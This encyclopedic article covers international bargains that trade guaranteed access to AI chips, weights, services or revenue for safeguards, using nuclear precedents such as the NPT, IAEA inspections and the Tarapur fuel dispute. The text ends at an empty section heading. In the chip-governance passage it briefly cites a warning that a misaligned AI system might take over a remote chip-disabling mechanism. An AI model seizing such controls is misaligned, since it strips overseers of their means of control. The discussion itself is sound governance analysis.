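# International guarantees of access to AI technology in exchange for safeguards

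## What an access-for-safeguards bargain is

An access-for-safeguards bargain is an international agreement in which a country, the recipient, gives up some uses of a powerful technology and accepts inspection of the rest in return for a promise of continued access. The supplier, a state or firm, makes that promise, called an access guarantee, and agrees to keep providing the technology on stated terms. Safeguards are the limits, security measures and inspections that the recipient accepts. The term comes from the nuclear field, where it means the inspection system of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The best-known bargain of this kind is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which members without nuclear weapons renounce them but keep a claim to civilian nuclear technology. Researchers have proposed similar bargains for artificial intelligence (AI), chiefly for frontier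 models, which are those at or near the highest capability available at the time.

A lagging country that follows common AI safety rules may hold back an industry it is still trying to build, whether or not its neighbours follow them too. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, argue that access can give such a country a reason to comply, because a state that receives AI only while it keeps the rules has something to lose by breaking them. *The IAEA Solution*, a formal model of technological competition, reaches a related result. In the model, new technologies benefit whoever deploys them but create risks for everyone. A leader and a laggard can sometimes reduce those risks if the laggard stays out of one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries. The pact is self-enforcing because each side does better by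 keeping it than by breaking it. However, Dennis and colleagues note that sharing technology can also narrow a gap so far that a lagging state enters a race it would otherwise have sat out.

### Aid, trade and export control

With aid, the giver asks for nothing in return. A donor that pays for computing time so that developers in a poor country can build a medical application is giving aid, however advanced the technology. Much writing on AI does not distinguish aid from a bargain. Dennis and colleagues define AI benefit sharing as any effort to support or speed up international access to AI's benefits, which includes both gifts and conditional deals. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, by Okolo, Reis and colleagues, includes a condition in its definition, that people should have access to AI's gains "under conditions of safety", and makes preventing the spread of dangerous capabilities one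 pillar of its scheme. That is closer to a bargain, but a bargain also requires a binding commitment from a supplier.

Ordinary trade does not guarantee the buyer future supply. The European Union is roughly in this position with American AI. In June 2026 it joined Pax Silica, a US initiative to build an allied supply chain for AI. Reiners (2026), in the opinion article *Washington Could Defuse Europe’s “Kill Switch” Fears*, reports that France dropped its objections after informal guarantees that members need not copy US export controls on chips. The EU got no guarantee, even an informal one, of future access to advanced US chips or models, although its most senior digital official, Roberto Viola, had made that his top priority in Washington.

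An export control is a law that requires government permission to transfer goods, software or technology to foreign countries or persons. It restricts access without guaranteeing it to anyone. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) describes the October 2022 US controls on advanced chips as the beginnings of a de facto non-proliferation regime, but they resemble only the restrictive side of the nuclear treaty. Preferential access under an export control is not a guarantee either, since the government can withdraw it. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a framework that gave eighteen close allies preferential access, but the Trump administration rescinded it that May, before its main obligations took effect (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026, *Sovereign by necessity*).

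Export controls have another gap that gives suppliers a practical reason to prefer a bargain. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the chip controls assume that someone can verify who uses a chip, and for what, after it is sold, but they provide no way to do this. A recipient that has agreed to inspection could make this verification possible.

### The four parts

Any such bargain has to settle what the recipient gives up, what the supplier provides, how each side checks the other, and what happens after a breach.

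The recipient might agree to cap the computing power it uses to train models, not to pass chips to third countries, or to guard model weights. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run it. These commitments all bear on misuse, but suppliers may want other things too. Dennis and colleagues mention restrictions on developing competing models and requirements to use only the provider's cloud. Woodward and Rogoyski add limits on technology cooperation with China and pressure to buy from favoured sellers. A recipient may consider such terms a fair exchange, but calling them safeguards confuses whether the technology is safer with whether the supplier's position is stronger.

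The supplier's side of the bargain is usually too vague. Article VII of the draft in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) would have each member "collaborate in good-faith" on measures to distribute the potential benefits of safe AI around the world. A government could not tell from this what it would receive, how much, from whom or by when, so it could hardly show later that anyone had broken the promise. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest more definite terms: published criteria for any restriction, advance consultation, exemptions for allies, and remedies.

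Even a definite guarantee loses value quickly if it names a particular model. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that better algorithms alone halve the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, after two years, a model as capable as the promised one would take about an eighth of the computing power to train, and the recipient could perhaps build it or buy it elsewhere. A guarantee meant to last has to refer to a standard that changes over time, such as whatever the supplier sells to its customers at home.

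The supplier and the recipient each need to check on the other. The supplier wants to know what the recipient does with the technology. If the recipient rents computing power from a cloud company, the company can classify the workloads on its own machines, as Dennis and colleagues suggest, and look for signs of forbidden training. If the recipient owns the machines, someone has to visit them or build the check into the hardware. Belfield would have an international agency monitor an agreement on chips, much as the IAEA does for the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The recipient will notice at once if a service stops, but it cannot observe in advance whether the supplier will stop it next year. It may also have trouble proving that a provider has slowed the service down or quietly substituted a weaker model.

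Past agreements offer a good deal of material on what happens when a state is suspected of breach. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), a set of case studies meant to inform AI agreements, covers that question. If the recipient breaches the bargain, the supplier can withdraw access that it has promised or begun to provide. The recipient also needs a remedy in case the supplier defaults. Dennis and colleagues are pessimistic about finding one. International commitments often lack strong enforcement, and countries have a poor record on aid. In 2023, only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded the UN's long-standing aid target of 0.7% of national income.

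### What "access to AI" can mean

"Guaranteed access" to AI could mean that a country receives the chips that AI runs on, the weights of a model, the use of a model that someone else runs, or a share of the income from AI.

| Form of access | What the recipient holds | Who can take it back | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Machines in its own data centre | Nobody, short of seizing them; the supplier can refuse the next shipment | Existing chips run until they fail or fall out of date |
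| Model weights | A copy of the model | Nobody, once the copy is in the recipient's hands; the developer can withhold the next model | Never, for the copy it has |
| Hosted service | An account and a contract | The provider, the cloud company or their governments | Within hours |
| Share of the proceeds | Money already received, or shares in a company or fund | The payer can stop later payments | At the next payment |

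Exported chips keep working even if the seller and buyer later fall out. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) treats this as the main weakness of selling hardware, because the seller can neither take back the chips nor control their end use, and a buyer can build up a large stock through individually harmless purchases. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, describes a scheme in which a chip works only while it holds an up-to-date digital licence, so a regulator could disable it by declining to issue the next one. A recipient of such chips would own the hardware but depend on a foreign regulator for permission to use it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) discusses a similar form of remote disabling but warns that attackers, or even a misaligned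 AI system, might gain control of the mechanism. It reserves the idea for cases where the expected harm from AI is extremely high.

Weights are more durable still, since a file does not wear out. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download and run. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that governments store such weights at home, because a download site can close like any other service. A developer could also license a closed model and hand over a copy. Either way, the recipient needs chips to run the model. Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese firm Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot recommends running it on linked groups of 64 or more AI chips. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a national facility for running models of this sort would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. That is far less than it costs to train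 frontier models, but a state that has only the chips or only the weights of a good model has very little.

A hosted service is AI that runs on the provider's or a cloud company's computers. The user reaches it over the internet and never holds the weights, so the provider can end access at any time. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, to suspend foreign access to two of them. The order arrived at 5:21pm Eastern time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and a log that Willison (2026) published shows one user's access ending at 9:59pm. Rented chips also belong in this category, whatever the contract calls them, because the cloud company can shut off the customer at any point. A service may also end because the provider runs out of money; Woodward and Rogoyski point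 out that the leading AI firms depend heavily on continued investment.

Money differs from the other forms because the recipient can spend it on anything. Under the Windfall Clause, a 2019 proposal that Dennis and colleagues discuss, AI companies would commit in advance to give away part of any profits above a very high threshold. Under another scheme, a public body would buy shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends internationally. Money already spent is hard to recover, but the payer may back out of future payments. OpenAI, for example, initially capped its investors' returns, with the excess to go to a nonprofit, and later planned to abandon the cap to attract investors. Money also doesn't give the recipient the technology itself, which it can buy only if somebody is willing to sell.

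Dennis and colleagues list other things a supplier might share, including training for engineers and information about how developers build their models. These are hard to value in a treaty, but a supplier cannot take back training it has already given.

### Revocable access and enforceable safeguards

A cloud provider can easily shut off a customer. The 2023 know-your-customer proposal presents this as an advantage, because the supplier can adjust access as risks and geopolitical conditions change. Woodward and Rogoyski describe it as a national security risk. Both descriptions are accurate, but they differ because the proposal takes the supplier's position and Woodward and Rogoyski take the customer's.

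Access that a supplier cannot revoke reassures the recipient but removes the supplier's main means of enforcing the safeguards. If a supplier delivers a large stock of chips and a copy of a strong model, it cannot take them back when the recipient later expels the inspectors. Dennis and colleagues argue more generally that, under some forms of access, AI capabilities that have spread widely become practically impossible to restrict or recall. A supplier that provides only a hosted service can respond to a violation the same day. But it can also cut off a recipient that has kept every rule, over a tariff dispute or a change of government, and the recipient has no technical means of preventing this.

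The recipient's concession makes the problem worse, because a country that relied on a guarantee may have let its domestic AI effort lapse, and assembling the power supply and skilled workforce for a new one takes years. Dennis and colleagues warn that a supplier's sudden withdrawal could leave such a country more vulnerable than if it had never received the promise. The recipient therefore needs a credible commitment, which is a promise the supplier will still have reason to keep when it is tempted to break it.

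Satellite navigation gives some idea of what states do when they doubt such a promise. For years the United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal, and after it stopped in 2000 it kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Other powers responded with their own systems: Galileo in Europe, BeiDou in China and a restored GLONASS in Russia. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate the total cost at tens of billions of dollars. Russia and China would probably have wanted their own systems anyway, so Galileo, built by American allies, is better evidence of the effect of doubt. Woodward and Rogoyski draw two lessons from it that do not fit together well. In one passage they say that assurances are never fully credible, and in another that the trouble comes when assurances are absent or weak. The negotiated guarantees they recommend for AI might stop allies from building substitutes if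 the GPS assurances were merely weak, but not if no assurance is ever fully credible.

How quickly a supplier can revoke access may matter as much as whether it can. A supplier that sells chips outright still has some leverage, because the buyer will want to replace them as newer, more efficient chips come out. Withholding replacements takes years to have much effect, so it is of little use in an emergency, but it gives the recipient time to find another source. The supplier of a hosted service can cut off access immediately, which leaves the recipient almost no time to find an alternative.

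## How existing treaties trade technology for restrictions

As governments put together the nuclear bargain between 1953 and 1968, they made the safeguards steadily more exact but never did the same for the promise to share technology. The most common type of nuclear power reactor runs for a year or more on one load of fuel, so a supplier that stops deliveries applies pressure slowly, much as a chip seller would.

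### From Atoms for Peace to the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The first American proposal, the Baruch Plan, went well beyond inspection. Presented to the United Nations in 1946, it would have given an international body control of the raw materials and a monopoly on every dangerous nuclear activity. According to one explanation reported by Hatz (2025) in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, the plan failed because the Soviet Union saw it as an attempt to cement American dominance.

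President Dwight Eisenhower proposed something smaller in his *Atoms for Peace* speech (1953). The leading nuclear powers would each give some uranium and fissionable material to a new international agency, which would hold it in a "bank" and allocate it to agriculture, medicine and especially electricity in countries short of power. Eisenhower thought it a great virtue that the plan could start before countries agreed on a worldwide inspection system. He therefore said very little about what recipients would owe in return. The plan would serve arms control by shrinking the donors' military stockpiles as they filled the bank.

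The Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which opened for signature in October 1956, set conditions on nuclear assistance. The agency was to spread the peaceful use of atomic energy and ensure, "so far as it is able", that its help served no military purpose. A country that wants help with a project must promise not to put the help to military use and must admit inspectors, who have access "at all times to all places and data" that the safeguards cover. If the country breaks the agreement and does not correct the breach within a reasonable time, the agency's Board of Governors can suspend the assistance and call for the return of materials and equipment.

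Suppliers committed to much less than recipients did. Members "may" offer nuclear material to the agency, in whatever quantities they think advisable. A member that has made an offer must deliver on request and without delay. This is the closest the Statute comes to guaranteeing access, but the member can change the quantity at any time with the Board's approval. The remedies against suppliers are also weaker. If a supplier fails to deliver, only the Statute's general provisions on legal disputes and on suspending members that persistently violate it apply. The agency's bank of nuclear material hardly mattered, because most countries bought their reactors and fuel directly from other governments and their firms.

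These early safeguards applied only to imported items, so a country could run a foreign reactor under inspection and a home-built one next door without inspection. India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the NPT, still have agreements of this type. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that, for 2024, the IAEA could conclude only that the specific items under safeguards in those three countries had remained in peaceful use.

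The NPT, which opened for signature in July 1968, extended inspection to a country's entire peaceful nuclear industry. Under Article I, the nuclear-weapon states, meaning those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967, may not transfer nuclear weapons to anyone or help others make them. Under Article II, all other members renounce nuclear weapons. Article III requires them to accept safeguards, and Article IV promises access to peaceful nuclear technology. Hatz reports an argument that the treaty became possible only when the two superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop the bomb from spreading further. If so, the main suppliers had strong reasons of their own to want the restrictions, and they offered the technology to get other countries to agree.

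### The wording of Articles III and IV

The two articles differ sharply in precision, as the UN disarmament office's text of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* shows.

| | Article III: safeguards | Article IV: technology |
|---|---|---|
| Who owes the duty | Each member without nuclear weapons | All members, with extra help from those "in a position to do so" |
| What they owe | Acceptance of IAEA safeguards under a negotiated agreement | To "facilitate" the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information |
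| How much | All nuclear material in all peaceful activities under the state's control, anywhere | No amount |
| By when | For original members, talks start within 180 days of the treaty's entry into force; the agreement takes effect within 18 months of the start of talks | No date |
| Who checks | The IAEA | Nobody |

An inspector can establish whether a state has declared its uranium, but nobody can establish whether NPT members have met their Article IV duty to facilitate the "fullest possible exchange" of peaceful nuclear technology. Because that duty falls on every member at once, a country that wants a reactor and cannot get one will also struggle to say which member is at fault. It has nowhere to take the complaint either, because the NPT has no clause on settling disputes, only a conference every five years to review how the treaty is working.

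Article IV has more legal force as a limit on inspection. Under Article III, safeguards must comply with Article IV and avoid hampering a member's economic or technological development, so a government can cite Article IV's promise of technology when it thinks inspectors have gone too far.

The treaty's most definite promise of technology is in Article V, which covers peaceful nuclear explosions. Engineers at the time hoped to use these to dig canals and harbours. Members without nuclear weapons would receive the benefits without discrimination, at a charge that was as low as possible and excluded the cost of research. No country ever obtained an explosion under this article. Its price and terms were fairly clear, but it covered only one technology, and interest in that technology disappeared.

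Article IV of the NPT says the treaty does not affect countries' "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy. An article in the IAEA Bulletin (2005) describes the treaty as a system of rewards and benefits for countries that forgo nuclear weapons, as diplomats often do, but this does not quite fit the text, since a right that countries already have is an odd reward. The right holds "in conformity with Articles I and II", and the drafters did not mention Article III, on safeguards. That omission let a state argue that it kept the right even if it breached its safeguards agreement, as long as it had not tried to build a weapon. In 1995 the members adopted a political statement that added Article III to the list, but they did not amend the treaty.

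### How inspectors keep count

The basic method of safeguards dates from the IAEA's 1965 rules, which the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) reprints with their 1966 and 1968 extensions. A state first sends the agency the design of each plant, so that inspectors can work out how to monitor it. The plant keeps accounts of its nuclear material and a log of its operations. The state uses these records to report what material has come in, what has gone out, what remains and where it is, and it must report any unusual loss without delay. Inspectors audit the records and measure the material.

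The same rules protect the recipient. The IAEA must keep inspections to the minimum that will work. Inspectors may not operate a plant or direct its staff, and they must guard commercial secrets. The agency cannot ask a state to stop building or running a plant without an explicit decision by its Board.

Under NPT agreements, inspectors account for all of a country's declared nuclear material. For each plant and period, they take the opening stock, add what the plant received or produced, subtract what left, and compare the result with the closing stock. The difference is called "material unaccounted for". It is rarely zero, even when nobody has diverted any material, because nobody can measure powders and solutions perfectly. At a plant that separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year from spent reactor fuel, a 1% measurement error would come to 80 kilograms.

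To judge whether a discrepancy matters, the IAEA uses the "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material that could be enough to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacture. For plutonium this is 8 kilograms, so the 80 kilograms in the example could be enough for ten explosives. The agency also estimates how long a well-prepared state would need to turn each material into metal bomb parts. The quantities and conversion times below are from the IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary. The last column gives the agency's traditional timeliness goals, the longest that a diversion should go undetected.

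| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as a compound | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as a compound | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

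The detection goals at best match the conversion times, and for metal they are much too slow. A state that already had plutonium metal and a tested workshop could finish the weapon parts before the next monthly inspection. Ordinary reactor fuel gives much more warning, which is why suppliers worry far more about plants that enrich uranium or separate plutonium than about reactors. It is also hard to see what the equivalent of 8 kilograms of plutonium would be for AI, since, as Hatz points out, AI has no obvious counterpart to weapons-grade material.

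A state can try to hide missing material from inspectors, for example by replacing real fuel with dummy fuel or by borrowing material from another plant during an inspection. Seals, cameras and laboratory samples make this harder. But accounting can only show that a declaration is correct, and a state may have left a whole programme out of it, as Iraq, an NPT member, did in the 1980s. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller 2017) describes how Iraq obtained enrichment technology largely undetected and was probably only a few years from a rudimentary weapon when the Gulf War interrupted its programme.

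The IAEA responded in 1993 with a programme to check whether declarations were complete as well as correct. It could adopt some of the measures under its existing powers, but the rest needed new consent from states and became the Model Additional Protocol of 1997. A state that accepts the protocol also reports on its uranium mines and on work that involves no nuclear material, such as making centrifuge parts. Inspectors can visit more places at short notice and take environmental samples, which may contain traces of undeclared work. If they find no warning signs, the IAEA can draw what it calls the broader conclusion, that all of the country's nuclear material remains in peaceful activities. The protocol is voluntary, so a state that is hiding nuclear work can decline it.

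### Suppliers' conditions and the right to enrich

Article IV left open what suppliers had to share, and the suppliers settled the question among themselves. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The main exporters then formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an informal body whose members agree on common conditions for nuclear exports. Buyers must accept IAEA safeguards on their imports and commit to peaceful use. In 1978 the United States began to require safeguards on all of a customer's nuclear facilities, including those the customer had built itself, and the group adopted this rule in 1992. The American law also applied to supplies already under contract, including those for India's Tarapur power station.

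Buyers had few alternatives to the Nuclear Suppliers Group. According to Miller, only twelve countries made fuel for light-water reactors, the most common type, in 2017, and eleven of them belonged to the group. Its guidelines call for particular restraint over enrichment and reprocessing technology, and since 2011 they have set criteria for such sales that include NPT membership. Recipients outside the group have no vote on these rules. In 2008, at American urging, the group exempted India from its rule requiring safeguards on all nuclear facilities, though India had tested nuclear weapons and never joined the NPT. Many of these recipients resent the exception. The IAEA's own aid does not depend on NPT membership either. *Nuclear Nonproliferation*, a report by the US Congress's audit office (GAO), lists assistance that the IAEA gave to countries outside the treaty between 1997 and 2007.

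The most persistent dispute is over enrichment. A centrifuge plant that makes reactor fuel, usually at 3 to 5% uranium-235, can also make bomb material at around 90%. Iran and many developing countries hold that the right in Article IV covers enrichment for peaceful purposes, and Iran Daily presents Article IV as an explicit recognition of that general right. Miller agrees that the technology covered can include enrichment and reprocessing plants, and cites two authors who call this a "giant loophole". American officials have replied that the treaty never mentions enrichment and that the right depends on compliance with the rest of the treaty.

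The argument conflates two claims. The first is that a member may enrich uranium on its own if it does so peacefully and under safeguards. The text supports this fairly well, since Article IV covers the "production" of nuclear energy and nothing elsewhere prohibits enrichment. The second is that somebody must sell the member the equipment, and the text's only support for this is the duty to facilitate exchange. The United States seems to accept the distinction in practice. Cleary's *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel Making* recounts that the United Arab Emirates gave up making nuclear fuel in 2009 as a condition of its cooperation agreement with Washington, and that Taiwan later did the same. Washington would have had little reason to negotiate such promises if the NPT already prohibited enrichment.

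Disputes also arise over ordinary technical aid. When the IAEA Board restricted help to Iran in the 2000s, developing countries including Cuba, Indonesia and Syria complained that the aid programme had become a political tool, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Technical Cooperation*. Western diplomats replied that the Board could not support projects that might lead to proliferation. Both sides could cite the treaty, which has no test for whether a restriction on aid is a legitimate condition or a breach.

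### Whether peaceful help spread the bomb

Training and equipment for a peaceful nuclear programme also bring a country closer to a weapon, so offering them in exchange for restrictions could defeat its own purpose. Fuhrmann (2009) argues in *Spreading Temptation* that it did. Fuhrmann compared more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements, signed by pairs of countries between 1950 and 2000, with the record of weapons programmes. Countries that received peaceful help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to build a bomb, especially if they also faced security threats. This was true even of help that seemed harmless, such as training scientists, and Fuhrmann concludes that no assistance is "proliferation-proof".

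Four scholars responded to Fuhrmann the following year in Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues (2010), *Correspondence*. One of them, Matthew Kroenig, had blamed proliferation on a much narrower class of help: bomb designs, large transfers of weapons-usable material, and plants for enrichment or reprocessing. If Kroenig is right, suppliers can keep selling reactors and withhold a short list of items, but if Fuhrmann is right, the bargain itself is risky.

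In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, Brown and Kaplow (2014) studied the IAEA's own technical aid, which earlier studies had mostly left out. For each country and year from 1972 to 2000, they counted active projects related to the fuel cycle, such as uranium exploration, fuel manufacture and reactor operation. An increase from the average of 0.7 projects to 4.1 raised the predicted chance that a country had a weapons programme from 0.14% to 0.75%. For a country with Iran's characteristics in 2000, the same increase added 12 percentage points. Once they accounted for IAEA projects, bilateral agreements no longer had a statistically significant effect. This counts against Fuhrmann's result, though Brown and Kaplow cover a shorter period.

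A government that already wants a bomb may ask for exactly these projects, which would produce the same correlation. Brown and Kaplow tried to separate the two explanations by looking at aid given three years earlier. Earlier aid still predicted the start of a weapons programme, but only at the 10% significance level, weaker than the usual standard. It did not predict whether a country would continue an existing programme. A former IAEA inspector also told them that all the uranium in Pakistan's weapons programme came from sources that the agency's aid had helped to develop. That is one person's account, but it shows how a project could satisfy every safeguard and still help a weapons programme.

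Miller reaches nearly the opposite conclusion by counting power reactors instead. Between 1954 and 2000, a country with a working power reactor had a 0.17% chance of starting a weapons programme in any year, against 0.25% for a country without one. When Miller included reactors under construction, the chance was higher for countries with reactors, at 0.51% against 0.20%. These percentages imply only about fifteen new weapons programmes in the whole period, so one or two cases can change the answer. Miller then ran nine statistical models, some with controls for wealth, industry or security threats. The estimated effect of nuclear power was not distinguishable from zero in any of them, and it was negative in seven. Of the countries that did seek weapons, four of the nine with a power programme got them, as did three of the eight without one.

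Miller argues that a power programme makes a bomb technically easier but politically harder to build. The programme attracts inspectors and intelligence agencies, and other countries can withdraw their support for it. In 2017, 31 countries ran nuclear power stations but far fewer made the fuel, so most would have risked losing their supply by seeking a weapon. Hymans (2011) goes further and argues that civil nuclear cooperation can hold back a developing country's capacity to build weapons.

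These findings conflict less than they appear to. More than twenty of the countries in Fuhrmann's data signed nuclear power agreements but never started building a power reactor. They may have gained knowledge from the cooperation, but they never came to depend on foreign fuel. The projects Brown and Kaplow studied also passed on skills that a supplier cannot take back. The evidence is thin, but on the whole it suggests that help is safer when the recipient needs continuing supplies than when it learns to do without them. However, a recipient that needs continuing supplies is also the most exposed to a cut-off.

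### The biological, chemical and ozone treaties

The drafters of the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 borrowed the NPT's language. Under Article X, members agree to facilitate the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for the peaceful use of biological agents. The convention has no inspectorate to check whether members share technology or refrain from making weapons, and the Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme while a member. *Governing dual-use technologies* notes that the United States later rejected a proposed verification method because it might expose proprietary information, so the fear of losing technology also helped to keep safeguards out.

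Article XI of the Chemical Weapons Convention repeats the phrase but adds firmer duties. Members may not keep restrictions on trade in chemicals with one another that are incompatible with their obligations under the convention, and they must review their national rules. A restrictive law is easier to challenge than a failure to share technology. The convention also restricts trade in the most sensitive chemicals with countries outside it, and, as *Governing dual-use technologies* describes, its inspectorate supports members' peaceful work in chemistry. The Australia Group, a group of mostly Western exporters, has nevertheless continued to coordinate its own export controls on chemicals and equipment. Its members say these controls serve the convention, while some developing countries say they violate Article XI.

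The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, comes much closer to a guarantee. Developing countries with low consumption got ten extra years to meet the limits. In 1990 the members agreed to set up a fund, financed by rich countries, to cover the agreed extra costs of compliance. They also wrote into Article 5 that developing countries' ability to meet their obligations "will depend upon" the finance and technology they receive. If a country cannot comply because the help falls short, it can notify the other members, who must decide what to do at their next meeting. Until that meeting, nobody can start non-compliance proceedings against it for those unmet obligations.

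The NPT offers a recipient no such remedy. The Montreal Protocol also put pressure on countries to join by requiring members to stop trading in the controlled chemicals with non-members. Every member of the United Nations has since joined. The ozone problem was easier in some ways, because substitutes for the chemicals soon became available and engineers could estimate the cost of converting a factory. Developing countries also had unusual bargaining power. China and India could have undone much of the benefit by expanding their own production of refrigerants, and they joined only after the members had agreed on the fund.

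## Nuclear fuel cut-offs and the guarantees that followed

In 1963 the United States signed an agreement to fuel a power station at Tarapur, on India's west coast, for thirty years, but stopped supplying fuel after seventeen. India went into its next nuclear negotiation with Washington wanting protection against another cut-off. Iran helped pay for Eurodif, an enrichment plant in France, but never received fuel from it, although the Iranian government was the first to cancel. Iran has since cited Eurodif as a reason to enrich its own uranium.

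### What the United States promised at Tarapur

The station had two American reactors with a combined output of about 380 megawatts. Under the 1963 agreement, which the IAEA's *The Text of the Safeguards Agreement Relating to the Bilateral Agreement* (1971) reprints, the United States would sell India "as needed, all requirements" of enriched uranium for the station, up to 14,500 kilograms of uranium-235. India agreed to fuel the station only with this uranium. It also promised not to use the material for weapons or weapons research, and it admitted American inspectors, whose work the IAEA took over in 1971. India stated that it accepted safeguards on the reactors themselves only because they would use American fuel.

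The agreement left India badly exposed to a cut-off. India could hold only one full load of fuel plus whatever extra both governments thought necessary for continuous operation, so it could not build a large reserve. If India broke its guarantees and did not correct the breach, the United States could end the agreement and take back its equipment and fuel, but India had no corresponding remedy if deliveries stopped.

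The plutonium for India's 1974 test came from a Canadian-supplied reactor, not from the Tarapur power station. However, that reactor probably contained American heavy water, and the United States had warned India in 1970 not to use American materials in any explosive. India called the test peaceful. The United States kept supplying fuel for Tarapur after India explicitly promised to use it only in the power station.

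Fuel deliveries to India became unreliable well before they ended. In early 1978 India was waiting for a licence for 7.6 tonnes of fuel, and its government told the Lok Sabha (1978), the lower house of parliament, that the shipment was late because the US Congress was debating a non-proliferation bill.

### How the 1978 Act changed the terms

That bill became the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act in March 1978. India could not meet the Act's requirement for safeguards on every nuclear facility, because foreign inspectors did not visit several of its home-built plants. Congress allowed a grace period, so the requirement would apply only to licence applications filed after 10 September 1979 and to earlier applications if the first shipment "would occur" after 10 March 1980. The shipment date was meant to prevent exporters from avoiding the rule by applying early for many years' supply.

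The Act divided the decision among three bodies. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), an independent agency, judged whether an export met the legal conditions. If the NRC could not approve it, the president could still authorise the shipment after finding that refusal would seriously damage American non-proliferation aims or endanger national security. Congress then had sixty days of session to block the shipment by a vote of both chambers.

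The exporting company had applied to send two annual shipments of fuel to Tarapur, in September 1978 and August 1979, and both applications were still pending when the March 1980 deadline passed. The NRC concluded that the new condition therefore applied. The State Department replied that both shipments had been planned for earlier dates and that only government delays had held them up. In June President Jimmy Carter authorised the export of nearly 40 tonnes of fuel, partly to avoid giving India grounds to claim that the United States had broken the agreement (Carter, 1980, *Export of Special Nuclear Material and Components to India*). The House of Representatives voted 298 to 98 to stop the shipment, but the Senate let it go ahead by 48 votes to 46 after Carter telephoned wavering senators from Air Force One, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*.

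India received very little fuel as a result of Carter's victory. The shipment due for 1979 arrived, but the one for 1980 had not left by April 1981, and Washington had not acted on India's next application. The United States had promised fuel for another thirteen years, but supply had come to depend on how a regulator interpreted two words in a statute, and then on a two-vote margin in the Senate.

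### Who broke the agreement

The Lok Sabha's *Reported Decision of United States Government to Terminate Nuclear Fuel Supply Agreement* (1981) records an April 1981 debate in which India's foreign minister, P. V. Narasimha Rao, gave his government's account. Rao said that the United States, not India, had violated the agreement. He argued that a law passed in 1978 could not apply retroactively to a 1963 agreement that had the force of a treaty, and that some of the delays had been so long that they nearly amounted to default. When India formally asked for assurances of timely supply, he said, the Americans formally replied that the agreement made assurances unnecessary, but informally let India know that further supplies would not come easily. That April, they suggested an "amicable termination".

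At hearings before the U.S. Senate (1980), Deputy Secretary of State Warren Christopher testified for the administration that India had met its obligations under the 1963 agreement. The administration later said it could not deliver the fuel because U.S. law forbade it. Senators John Glenn and Abraham Ribicoff opposed the shipment because of India's wider conduct. They argued that India had misused peaceful supplies in 1974 and refused full inspection ever since, and that an exception for India would make it very hard to refuse anybody else.

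India had the better case on the text of the agreement. The agreement made equipment exports subject to American laws and licensing rules but attached no such condition to fuel, although it left delivery terms to a later contract. The American right to suspend covered breaches of India's guarantees about Tarapur and its fuel, and the 1974 device had used neither the plant nor its fuel. In American courts a later statute overrides an earlier agreement, but under international law a domestic statute does not normally excuse breaking a treaty. The administration could therefore have been right that it had no power under American law to ship the fuel, and still have been in breach of the agreement.

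The used fuel gave India some leverage of its own. Henry Rowen, a Stanford professor who testified against the shipment, said the used fuel contained more than 1,000 kilograms of plutonium. By the IAEA's measure of 8 kilograms per explosive, that could be enough for about 125 explosives. India held that its promise not to separate this plutonium without American consent would lapse if American deliveries stopped. Rowen called the plutonium "a kind of hostage" and advised Congress not to give in, since India's obligations would expire in 1993 anyway. The administration cited the same threat as a reason to approve the shipment. It warned that India might otherwise reprocess the fuel and expel the inspectors, which would have been the first withdrawal of IAEA safeguards anywhere. The administration also held that the American veto over reprocessing would survive even if the United States stopped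 supplying fuel. *Making A Mess*, an Indian editorial by Jain, called that view unreasonable.

### The substitute suppliers

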